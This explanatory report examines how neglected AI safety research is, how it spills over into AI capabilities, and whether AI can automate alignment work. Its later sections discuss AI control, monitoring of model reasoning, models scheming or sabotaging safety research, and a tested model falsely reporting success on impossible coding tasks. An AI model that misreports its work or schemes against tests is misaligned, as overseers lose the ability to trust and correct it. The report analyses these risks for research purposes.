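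ETO's share is lower despite the broader definition because it compares safety research with all AI research, including thousands of applied papers that would never appear at a top conference. Its data also stop in 2024, before much of the recent growth.

Narrower collections are far smaller. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers 1,780 safety papers published up to July 2025 and 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Counting both as safety research would roughly double the field. However, 95% of the papers did not engage with the tensions between the two fields, so an ethics paper is usually a poor substitute for a safety paper. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a still broader category, responsible AI, which includes privacy and environmental sustainability. A definition that broad makes safety look less neglected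 without adding anyone who works on preventing a catastrophe.

### Money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 philanthropic funders that together gave about $570 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals cover governance as well as technical research, and they count some money twice because the funders also give to one another.

More than half of the funding comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Its spending on technical safety, security and training new people rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

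Public money is harder to add up. The UK AI Security Institute runs a fund of over £27 million for alignment research, but companies and charities pay for part of it. In the United States, two government research agencies offer universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on topics such as interpretability and control.

AI investment in 2026 was on track to exceed the annual output of one of the world's 30 largest economies, which means roughly half a trillion dollars or more. Philanthropic funding for safety is less than 0.4% of that. The gap in research spending is probably much smaller, because most AI investment doesn't go to research (it includes data centres that serve customers) and the philanthropic total leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

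### What one more researcher adds

If returns are logarithmic, the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the number already in the field. An extra person in a field of 620 increases its effort by 0.16%. If a broader definition puts the field at 2,000, the increase is 0.05%.

The table compares an extra unit of effort in safety with one in the rest of AI. It assumes that the two fields are equally important and equally difficult, and differ only in size. The last column shows what happens if returns diminish more slowly, with progress growing as the square root of effort.

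| Measure of effort | Safety | Rest of AI | Safety's advantage, logarithmic returns | Safety's advantage, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers, 2026 | 999 | 10,980 | 11 times | 3.3 times |
| English-language articles, 2019–2024 | 56,000 | 1.94 million | 35 times | 5.9 times |
| Money, 2026 | $1.85 billion | $500 billion | 270 times | 16 times |

The figures in the bottom row are the least reliable, because the two sums pay for such different things. The conference figures are probably the best guide to current research, and they suggest an advantage of between 3 and 11 times.

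Very small topics may not follow either pattern. A new line of research often needs shared tools and a few people who can check one another's work before it produces much. Suppose a topic makes no progress with fewer than 20 researchers and has logarithmic returns above that number. If it has 10 researchers, an eleventh adds nothing. But funding 20 more at once produces about 12 times as much progress as adding 20 to a field of 600.

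This favours grants large enough to create a whole team. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

### What can cancel the advantage

Safety research has already lost much of the advantage it had from being neglected, because the field has grown. At the three conferences, there were about 65 other papers for every safety paper in 2023, but only 11 by 2026. If returns are logarithmic, safety's advantage shrank by about five-sixths in those three years. Staff numbers at safety organisations have grown more slowly, by about 21% a year. Even at that rate, someone who spends three years retraining will join a field almost 80% larger than when they started, and the later size determines how neglected the field is when they join.

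A shortage of mentors also limits what newcomers can add. Research fellowships, where beginners work under experienced researchers, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, three or four times the number of technical researchers at safety organisations in 2025. At MATS, a prestigious fellowship, about 80% of participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If only half of the 2026 fellows do the same, the field will more than double.

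Those organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise so many people, and they tend to hire only juniors who can work independently. One more junior researcher is therefore worth less than the formula suggests, while someone who can manage research is worth more. If four juniors achieve half of what they could with a good manager, hiring that manager adds as much as hiring two fully productive researchers. Recruiting more people will not fix the shortage of managers quickly. Kairos, which brings new people into AI safety, has raised $50 million for two years of work, but some of its recruits will need years of experience before they can supervise others.

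A shortage of grantmakers can also delay funding. Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world choose which AI safety projects to fund. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in their first year. According to the post, that money will usually go unspent for another year if the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker.

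A commenter found this puzzling and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that organisations like these might want money from other funders, might have uses for it that were good but not good enough to fund, or might be waiting for someone to review them. Only the last reason points to a shortage of grantmakers. The second suggests that returns on money are already diminishing at some well-known organisations. Coefficient Giving says there are now more promising projects than people to work on them, so an extra experienced person probably adds more than donating the amount of their salary would.

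Access to frontier models matters for some topics. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic often appear on safety papers because their staff mentor or work with outside researchers, who may get better access as a result. Other researchers can use open-weight models, which are only months behind. These models are good enough for many methods, but less so for studying behaviour that first appears in the newest models, such as recognising when someone is testing them.

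Finally, safety may be a harder problem. The logarithmic column assumes that a 1% increase in effort solves the same share of the problem in both fields. If it solves a tenth as much in safety, an 11-fold advantage falls to 1.1 and a 35-fold advantage to 3.5. Nobody has measured the relative difficulty well enough to rule out either result.

### Neglect when AI does the research

AI systems can now do research in both fields at a low cost per hour, so headcount is becoming a worse measure of neglect. If AI makes the research labour in each field ten times as large, safety keeps the advantage it gets from being small, because the ratio of labour between the fields has not changed.

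How much an extra person adds depends on whether people direct the AI systems or the systems work independently. If each person directs a team of AI researchers, a newcomer to a field of 620 also brings a team, and still raises total effort by 0.16%. If the AI systems work independently, the newcomer raises it by only 0.016%. If companies multiply the labour in capability research by ten but the labour in safety by only three, the ratio of capability papers to safety papers at conferences would rise from 11 to about 37, even if nobody changed jobs.

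When AI labour is plentiful, people who can judge whether the work is right may be scarce. Developers increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, including in safety tests, which makes the supervision harder for people to check. A safety topic with thousands of AI systems working on it could therefore still be neglected if only a few people can tell which results to believe.

### Crowded and thin kinds of safety research

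Interpretability accounts for 28% of the safety papers at the three conferences since 2019. Together with alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming, it accounts for 73%. But people are distributed differently across areas than papers are. The table shows the number of people in five areas, counting each organisation's whole technical safety staff under its main area.

| Area | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Researchers, 2025 |
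|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 122 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 100 |
| Multi-agent safety (problems among several AI systems) | 45 | 11 |
| Agent foundations (theory of how agents pursue goals) | 27 | 8 |
| AI control | 9 | 11 |

Testing for dangerous capabilities looks 12 times as neglected as interpretability if we count papers, but hardly more neglected if we count the people working on it. Evaluators at organisations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute often publish reports instead of conference papers. Funders have not neglected this area either. According to Longterm Wiki (2026), evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy had recorded for 2024. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), which follows 18 research directions since 2005, finds that funding and researchers' attention rarely match,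 and that one tends to lag the other by years.

AI control, multi-agent safety and agent foundations look neglected by both measures, so they are better candidates for extra researchers. This may already be changing for AI control. Redwood Research, which pioneered it, had about 10 technical researchers in 2025 and has since received more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving for the next two years.

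Researchers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to update the priorities in the *Singapore Consensus*. They concluded that forecasting AI's effects on society gets far too little attention in current research. They also found that few people audit how AI companies manage safety internally, for example whether staff pass on warnings about a dangerous model. Other priorities included protections that users cannot easily remove from open-weight models, and tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.

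For some problems, getting developers to use existing methods matters more than further research. The participants considered the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images comparatively mature, and thought existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Another researcher would add little there unless developers also started using those methods.

Some gaps would take a whole organisation to fill. The Coefficient Giving recruitment post mentions a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and technology to verify that countries or companies are keeping an agreement. Security experts are also in demand, especially at AI companies, but few programmes train people for this work.

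### Promises to spend more

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers argued in *Science* that large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Two years later, the participants in Singapore, whose steering committee included Bengio, wrote that investment in capabilities was still outpacing safety efforts.

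OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023. It set up a team to align superintelligent AI and said it would give this work, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. That amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's supply doubled every year, it would be only 1.25% of the total after four years. In May 2024, one of the team's leaders resigned and said the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team, and *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share.

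NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny* reports on testimony by Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher whose team closed in 2024. She said the company had become more focused on products over time.

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Those commitments weren't about spending, but the companies' retreat from them suggests that a voluntary spending target might not last either.

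Philanthropic promises have a mixed record. Coefficient Giving's spending has grown about as fast as it announced. The Navigation Fund once said it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, but according to Manifund this seems not to have happened. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI. By November, it had not published a list of recipients. A funder planning around these sums should give promised money much less weight than money researchers have received.

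### The data that would settle the question

AI companies could settle much of the dispute about the size of safety research by publishing how many people work on it and what share of the research budget it receives. They would need to use the same definitions and report work on catastrophic risks separately from ordinary product safety. The survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) already includes nine questions about companies' safety practices, frameworks and teams, so it would be a good place to collect these figures.

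Measuring what an extra researcher adds is harder. Funders could compare how much useful safety research applicants produced in the next few years if they only just received a grant or only just missed one. If both groups produced the same amount, the grants added little. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that had made 1,276 small grants by November 2026, probably has enough applicants for such a comparison.

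Researchers could measure how quickly returns diminish by giving teams of different sizes the same task, such as finding a hidden goal deliberately trained into a model. If a team of 20 finds the goal barely sooner than a team of 10, adding people to that kind of work would help little, even if few people do it now.

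## How much safety research speeds up capability

Safety research loses some of the advantage of being neglected if its results also speed up capability research. The earlier estimate that accidental spillover speeds up AI progress by less than 1% was a guess about safety research as a whole. The evidence on particular kinds of research is patchy but suggests that a few of them cause most of the spillover.

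### Three meanings of dual use

Researchers use the term "dual-use" in three ways that are easy to confuse. Outside AI, it usually describes a technology that people can use for good or ill, such as nuclear fission, which can be used to generate electricity or to make bombs. In AI safety, it often describes a method that improves both safety and capability. It can also describe a result that both good and bad later technologies depend on.

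A project can be dual-use in one of these senses but not the others. A filter that stops a chatbot from discussing certain subjects can help a censor without making the chatbot more capable. A theory of how neural networks learn might not improve any system today, but might let someone design a far more powerful one in ten years.

Prerequisites for later research may matter most for catastrophic risk, but testing a method on its own isn't enough to measure this effect. One alignment researcher compares AI research to a strategy game in which players unlock technologies along a branching tree. Some players want profit, some are curious, and some will build the first superintelligence they can, safe or not. Whether unlocking a technology helps therefore depends on what it leads to and what the other players do with it.

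### Measuring the overlap with benchmarks

*Safetywashing* was an early attempt to measure how much safety and capability overlap. The paper collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The weighted combination of these scores that best captured the differences between models accounted for about 71% of the variation, so the paper used it as a general capability score. It then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

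| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethical norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Answering hard science questions (GPQA) | 0.78 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

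The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the top four safety benchmarks behave like ordinary capability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. How closely a benchmark tracks capability can depend as much on the metric as on the subject. Two common metrics check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but one has a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy and the other only 0.20, because the first also rewards the model for being right.

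A high correlation between capability and scores on a safety test is a warning sign, but it shows only that more capable models tend to score better, not how much safety work improves capability. To measure that spillover, researchers would have to apply a safety method to a single model and see whether its capability changes. According to *Safetywashing*, researchers tend to drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a better model is an easy way to raise the score. The correlations are more useful for judging which safety problems would otherwise be neglected. If larger models will do better on a safety test anyway, safety researchers probably add little by working on it.

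Later studies confirm that capability scores are correlated. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single factor explains 79% of the variation in scores across 421 models. This could mean there is one underlying ability, or that several abilities have improved at the same time.

The results for safety are less stable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with two tests of academic knowledge. More capable models were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When the researchers extended the blackmail and leaks comparison to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16. The correlation between capability and resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34 in the larger group. Both changes could be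 due to chance. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests (−0.64 among seven models) also disappeared with 18 models.

Models from different developers often differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar. This suggests that developers can improve safety separately from capability, although Wang and colleagues did not test what caused the differences.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label rank models similarly, but safety tests labelled "refusal" or "bias" often don't, perhaps because each label covers several different things. A low correlation between one of these safety tests and capability is therefore weak evidence about the test's whole field.

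### Learning from human feedback

RLHF is the best-documented case of spillover. Paul Christiano, who led early work on it at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers need to build basic solutions before they can study how those solutions fail, such as when a model learns to mislead the people who rate it. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same technical ingredients. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then react more abruptly.

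Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thought RLHF had not been very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well.

A critic replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. No capability-focused lab except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, had set up its own version, so the critic doubted that RLHF would have arrived just as soon anyway. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a lot, and that ChatGPT was free and easy to use.

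Comparisons of two OpenAI models give some evidence of how much safety research speeds up capability, but they don't settle the question. OpenAI apparently trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. However, both models learned from human ratings, so the comparisons are weak evidence of the value of human feedback as a whole. OpenAI may also have changed the training data, which could explain part of the improvement.

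The other piece of evidence is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which reportedly did not use RLHF when it launched in 2023. The critic saw its hostile behaviour as proof that a company could not sell a chatbot trained without RLHF. Another commenter blamed poor training, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

The two sides also estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT. The critic thought its release had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, or 2–5% of the total for 2023. Christiano accepted that figure and estimated that the release brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, reasoning that the extra money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, and that the release had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

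The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, or at least four to eight weeks. Under the earlier 1% estimate, all accidental spillover would bring forward a system five years away by only 18 days. These are informed guesses, but if the critic is even roughly right, an average for all safety research is a poor guide to its most commercial projects.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capability. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that people should weigh the harm against the benefits. This is a good answer, and it also means that "someone else would have done it" is only a partial defence, because it applies to the benefits as well as the harm.

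The benefits depend heavily on whether RLHF leads to something better. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives each of today's approaches at most a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under human control.

### Scalable oversight and interpretability

Scalable oversight aims to supervise AI systems reliably when people cannot fully understand what the systems do. This research probably speeds up capability a lot, because a company that can grade work people don't fully understand can also use the grades to train more capable models. *Safetywashing* reports that researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean giving models feedback on each step of their reasoning and improving their performance in mathematics. Scores on the field's two standard datasets had correlations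 of 0.78 and 0.89 with capability. One of the two is GPQA, which its creators intended for oversight experiments but Wang and colleagues used to measure capability.

Supporters reply that people will need some form of scalable oversight to supervise superhuman systems, for instance to catch subtly malicious code. That may well be true, but it is a reason to accept the spillover and doesn't make it smaller. Researchers could reduce the spillover by testing oversight methods on deliberate deception like this instead of general question-answering.

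Interpretability is harder to judge. *Safetywashing* left it out because it had no well-established benchmarks. But it has clearly helped capability research at least once. Interpretability researchers had found "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In 2022, the researchers who built H3, an alternative to the standard transformer architecture, used a task based on this discovery to find out what earlier alternatives lacked, then designed H3 to provide it. H3 did not replace the transformer, so the effect on overall progress was probably small.

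### Robustness

Robustness research varies widely in how much it spills over into capability. Some of it makes models reliable on unusual but natural inputs. Scores on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary image recognition, so this work is hard to distinguish from making a better model. Resistance to deliberately calculated image distortions had a correlation of −0.42. In language models, scores on older robustness tests, which use things like typos and trick questions, also rise with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks does not.

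The alignment researcher who compared AI research to a strategy game argues that safety researchers cannot assume the spillover from robustness work into capability is negligible just because many other people work on AI. The 2022 ICML conference had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper was about a fiftieth of the conference's work on the topic that year. Most of those papers dealt with present-day applications, and the researcher guessed that only about ten people or teams were working on the kind of robustness that matters for superintelligence. If the area is that small, each safety researcher's contribution to safety is also larger.

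### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Tests can speed up capability research by giving companies a target. METR publishes a widely cited graph of AI systems' time horizon, the length of task they can complete, measured by how long it takes a person. *Measuring is not enough anymore* (2026), by a contributor to METR's tasks, argues that the graph both predicts and causes progress. It compares the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers came to treat that rate as the minimum they needed to keep up with their rivals, and invested accordingly.

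According to this argument, the graph can speed up progress even if no company trains its models on METR's tasks. The contributor thinks the work raises existential risk overall, but is unsure. The mechanism is plausible, although AI companies already had strong reasons to compete and many other benchmarks to compete on. Evidence that companies had changed their plans or budgets because of the graph would make the argument much stronger.

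Tests for specific dangers, such as knowledge of how to make biological weapons, are less likely to speed up capability research because few customers want a model more capable in these areas. Tests of hacking and AI research fall in between, because companies want some of those skills. *The Singapore Consensus* lists both among the abilities that evaluators need to assess, and warns that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. Developers therefore have reason to improve these tests despite some spillover into capability research.

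### Theory and the founding of labs

Theoretical safety work, such as defining what it would mean for an AI to share human values, is of little immediate use to people building products. Its long-term effect is much less certain, because capability research years later could build on a deep result about how agents learn or plan.

Safety-minded people may have sped up AI more by founding companies than by publishing research. One critic argues that, if founding companies counts as capability work, the safety community did a very significant share of all such work in the past decade. Few other researchers took AGI seriously, so those who did could set the direction by describing what advanced AI might look like and then building it. Another commenter expects much less of this in future, because many machine-learning researchers now take AGI seriously without encouragement. The risk of speeding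 up AI in this way is a reason to be careful about persuading people to start or join labs, but it isn't evidence against any particular kind of safety research.

### Progress that runs from capability to safety

In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment and monitoring had generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". If safety could advance only together with capability, funders could not put safety first. The case for slowing capability progress would also be weaker, because safety progress would slow too.

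However, only one of his two examples, RLHF, is a case of harmful spillover from safety research to capability. RLHF was a safety method that helped OpenAI build its early assistants. His other example, monitoring a model's written reasoning, became possible because of capability research on reasoning models, so it is a case of capability research helping safety.

There is little sign that monitoring models' reasoning has made them more capable. It may hold them back slightly, because OpenAI tries not to train models on how their reasoning looks. The company also hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable. This also had a commercial advantage, because rivals could less easily train their models on the reasoning.

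*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* (2026) studied how often safety research benefits from capability in this way. A language model sorted 477 papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 by whether their main result depended on frontier models. It found that 2.7% needed frontier models. Another 32.9% benefited from more capable models but could have established their main result without frontier models. The other 64.4% used weaker models or none.

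Control and monitoring had the highest share of papers that needed frontier models, at 8.9%. All 43 theory papers and 86.5% of the interpretability papers used weaker models or none. Among papers from frontier labs, 6.1% needed frontier models and 46.6% benefited from more capable models.

When the author sorted ten of the papers by hand, the language model's categories matched on only five, although they were never more than one category away on the four-point scale. The data also leave out unpublished work inside the labs, which is probably the most dependent on frontier models. But even if the true share were several times 2.7%, most published safety research would still not need the frontier to advance.

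This doesn't contradict Pachocki, who was describing progress at OpenAI. A company makes most use of methods that fit its newest models and improve its products, so safety and capability will look more closely linked from inside the company than they are across the field.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reads Pachocki as saying that companies can steer capability progress and have so far steered it largely towards self-improvement. The essay supports this reading. OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics research, but prioritises self-improvement and automated alignment research. A company that can choose between capabilities can also favour those that help safety more.

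Greater capability has mixed effects on safety. The textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities* points out that more capable models are better at avoiding harmful answers but may also become better at deceiving people.

### Keeping results secret

A lab could limit spillover by publishing only the safety results that are of little use to capability researchers. Scalable oversight research is an obvious candidate to withhold, and some researchers already expect labs not to publish it by default. However, withholding safety results leaves other labs' systems less safe.

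Suppose four labs each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one of them discovers a method that halves this risk.

| What the lab does | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Does not use the method | 7.8% |
| Uses the method but keeps it secret | 6.8% |
| Publishes it, and all four labs use it | 3.9% |

Publishing is better unless the spillover adds almost 3 percentage points of risk, which is a lot for a single method. The advantage of publishing shrinks if the other labs use only the parts that improve their products. Secrecy also looks better if those labs would soon discover the method themselves.

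A lab has options between full publication and secrecy. It could report that a safeguard works, and how well, without giving the details of the training. It could also share the method with other labs' safety teams, or let a trusted intermediary decide which details are safe to release. Nobody knows how often an intermediary could separate the details that help safety from those that help capability, especially for oversight methods, where the same details may help both.

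Secrecy can also make rivals less careful. In 2026, leaked details about design changes to OpenAI's models briefly made their reasoning look even harder to monitor than it was. Mowshowitz writes that Pachocki rushed to correct this because other labs might have given up on monitoring too in response. Labs should therefore be especially willing to publish which safeguards they still use and how well these work, since this does little to help capability researchers.

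### Which research has the most spillover

The ranking below covers only how much safety research speeds up capability, not its benefits, so a project with high spillover may still be worth doing. The order is a judgement based on the evidence above, and adjacent rows could easily swap places.

| Kind of research | Likely spillover | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | High | Fairly certain of its place, but not of the size |
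| Scalable oversight | Fairly high | Moderately certain |
| Measuring general ability | Moderate | Very uncertain |
| Interpretability | Low to moderate | Very uncertain |
| Robustness to deliberate attacks | Low | Moderately certain |
| Tests for specific dangers | Low | Moderately certain |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Low | Moderately certain |
| Theory | Very low so far | Moderately certain now, very uncertain in the long run |

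A controlled experiment would improve this ranking more than further correlations between benchmarks would. Researchers could give two teams copies of the same model and equal staff, time and computing power. One team would apply a safety method, and the other would try to make the model more capable. If capability scores rose by 0.3 points for the safety team and 3 points for the other, the direct spillover would be 10%, a figure that was only a guess in earlier calculations. Repeating the experiment for each kind of research would show whether the spillover from human feedback and oversight really differs from that of the rest.

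Such an experiment would miss the effects of a popular product or a new idea. To estimate those effects, companies could report which safety methods they use in their products and how much less customers use the products without them. Researchers could also count the capability papers that build on each kind of safety research five years after its publication.

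## Whether AI can speed up safety research as soon as capability research

The order in which AI automates safety and capability research could matter more than how many people work in each. Suppose AI makes capability research ten times faster in 2030 but does not do the same for safety research until 2032. In those two years, capability would advance by 20 years' worth at the old pace, while safety would advance by only two. If safety research sped up first, the figures would be reversed.

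Several researchers expect capability research to speed up first, mainly because its results are easier to check. But safety research usually needs less computing power, so extra labour should help it more.

### Three kinds of research

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith groups research by how people evaluate it. The easiest research to evaluate can be judged by a number. For example, researchers can tell whether a new training method worked by measuring whether it helps a language model predict internet text more accurately. Capability research has many such measures. Safety research has some too, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks or flatters its users.

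Ordinary empirical science is harder to check. Someone has to judge whether an experiment was well designed, what the results mean and what to try next. Carlsmith thinks scientists have a good record of making these judgements, because they can test predictions and check one another's mathematics. He counts a lot of safety research as ordinary science, including most interpretability work. Parts of capability research belong there too, since they take creativity and good judgement about experiments.

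Conceptual research is the hardest to check, because people can only think and argue about it. In safety, it includes working out how a future system might go wrong, and deciding whether the evidence is good enough to justify building it. A theory that people can test, such as Einstein's theory of relativity, doesn't count as conceptual in this sense. People have a much weaker record in conceptual research than in science, and experts often disagree indefinitely.

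Carlsmith would automate the empirical work first, then use huge amounts of it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work. For instance, AI researchers could run thousands of experiments on whether people reach better conclusions after watching AI systems debate. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build trustworthy AI researchers, as good as the best human experts, without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. The plan also needs time, because the empirical work has to produce useful results before capability research gets too far ahead.

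He mentions that conceptual research might be easier to automate because it doesn't have to wait for experiments. Not having to wait would let AI systems produce arguments faster, but it would not help people tell which ones are right.

### Tests that are too dangerous to run

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between direct tests and safe ones. For example, researchers can test a new drug directly by giving it to patients, which may kill them, or safely by trying it on cells in a dish, though the result may not carry over to people.

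Capability researchers can test their work fairly directly and safely. A company can put a model to work and see whether it makes money. If the model does badly, the company may lose money or face a lawsuit, but it can usually try again. Testing whether a model is productive is usually safe, although the model itself might still be dangerous, as *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* acknowledges.

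The most direct test of alignment would be to give a superintelligence enough power to do great harm and see what it does. If it were misaligned, researchers might not get a second attempt. They therefore have to rely on indirect tests, which may not measure what matters. For example, rewarding AI systems for research that looks good to human judges could teach them to produce research that only looks good.

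*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* replies that only the final goal of safety research is unusually hard to check. Judging whether a safety paper is technically correct, or whether other researchers will build on it, is no harder than in other fields. Medical researchers can't train an AI system by waiting to see whether each of its ideas cures Alzheimer's disease, because that takes too long. Capability researchers can also fool themselves, for instance by choosing a benchmark that makes their method look better than it is. AI companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to train AI researchers that do well without quick and reliable feedback, and the same training methods might work for safety.

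*From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that alignment problems may hold back capability research directly, because developers can't make good use of AI researchers they can't control. Both points make a very large gap between the fields less likely. But a company can still get a lot of capability research from an AI system that is reliable only when someone can check its results. And although medical researchers face long delays, they can run a clinical trial before millions of people take a drug, while nobody has an equally safe way to test a superintelligence.

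### How honest AI researchers could mislead people

An AI system could sabotage safety research on purpose. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that even AI systems doing safety research with no hidden goals could lead people to deploy a dangerous system.

One plan is for each generation of AI agents to help make the next one safe. The agents and their human colleagues collect evidence about the next generation, then combine it into an overall estimate of the chance that the new agents are scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which start work on their own successors.

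Individual safety results can be wrong because nobody can safely measure how a powerful system would behave if it had a real chance to do harm. Researchers instead test weaker models or look for signs of dishonesty inside the powerful one, then judge what the evidence implies. Capability researchers face fewer fuzzy tasks like this because they can usually measure what they want to improve.

The overall estimate can be wrong even if every result is right, because results that seem independent may share an assumption. Suppose people start with a 50% chance that a new model is scheming. An honest model always passes a certain kind of test, while a scheming one passes half the time. If the model passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rely on a mistaken theory, in which case a scheming model would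 pass every one. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 9%. A thousand more tests based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors of AI researchers to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some mistakes will also be ones a person wouldn't make. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model it is testing. Copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, and they may produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. Eventually, their arguments may be too difficult for any human to follow.

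Current models already misreport their work. When testers gave GPT-5.5 impossible coding tasks, it falsely reported success 29% of the time. People can easily catch many such errors today, but catching them will get harder as the tasks become more difficult.

In most sciences, later work corrects earlier mistakes. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's work persuaded them otherwise. Safety researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake if the first clear sign of it is a misaligned system that a developer has already deployed.

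### Possible remedies

One remedy is to train AI models on research tasks that people can grade and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. For example, a developer could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design better tests. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model will learn to predict the results of bad tests. It is also hard to confirm that a skill has carried over to a task nobody can grade.

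The other remedy is scalable oversight, which could break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. This helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Some would still be difficult, such as deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to a much larger one. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine the parts when they share assumptions, as the ten tests did.

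Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing these remedies on problems where someone knows the right answer. Experts could set tasks that non-experts can't grade, then see which methods help the non-experts grade them. Researchers could give an AI system the notes from a project completed after the system's training data ends, then compare its conclusions with the project's. One group of AI agents could hide errors in a collection of papers for another group to look for.

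Another proposal is to have an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies. It would be scored on how well a second system could predict the conclusions of the original research from these studies alone. People would then have much less to check and fewer shared assumptions to trace.

These arguments are strong against letting AI systems certify a superintelligence as safe, but weaker against using AI for safety research with clear tests, such as finding ways to get around a safeguard.

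### A forecast for ten research areas

In January 2026, one researcher tried to forecast which areas of AI research would be the first to go ten times as fast because of AI. The researcher chose five areas of safety and five of capability and scored each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, weighting the factors by how important they seemed. A higher score means AI should speed up the area sooner. The scores combine the researcher's ratings with those of three chatbots, in a ratio of five to three.

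The table shows the average scores on each factor and how much the factor adds to capability's overall lead.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capability | Effect on capability's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
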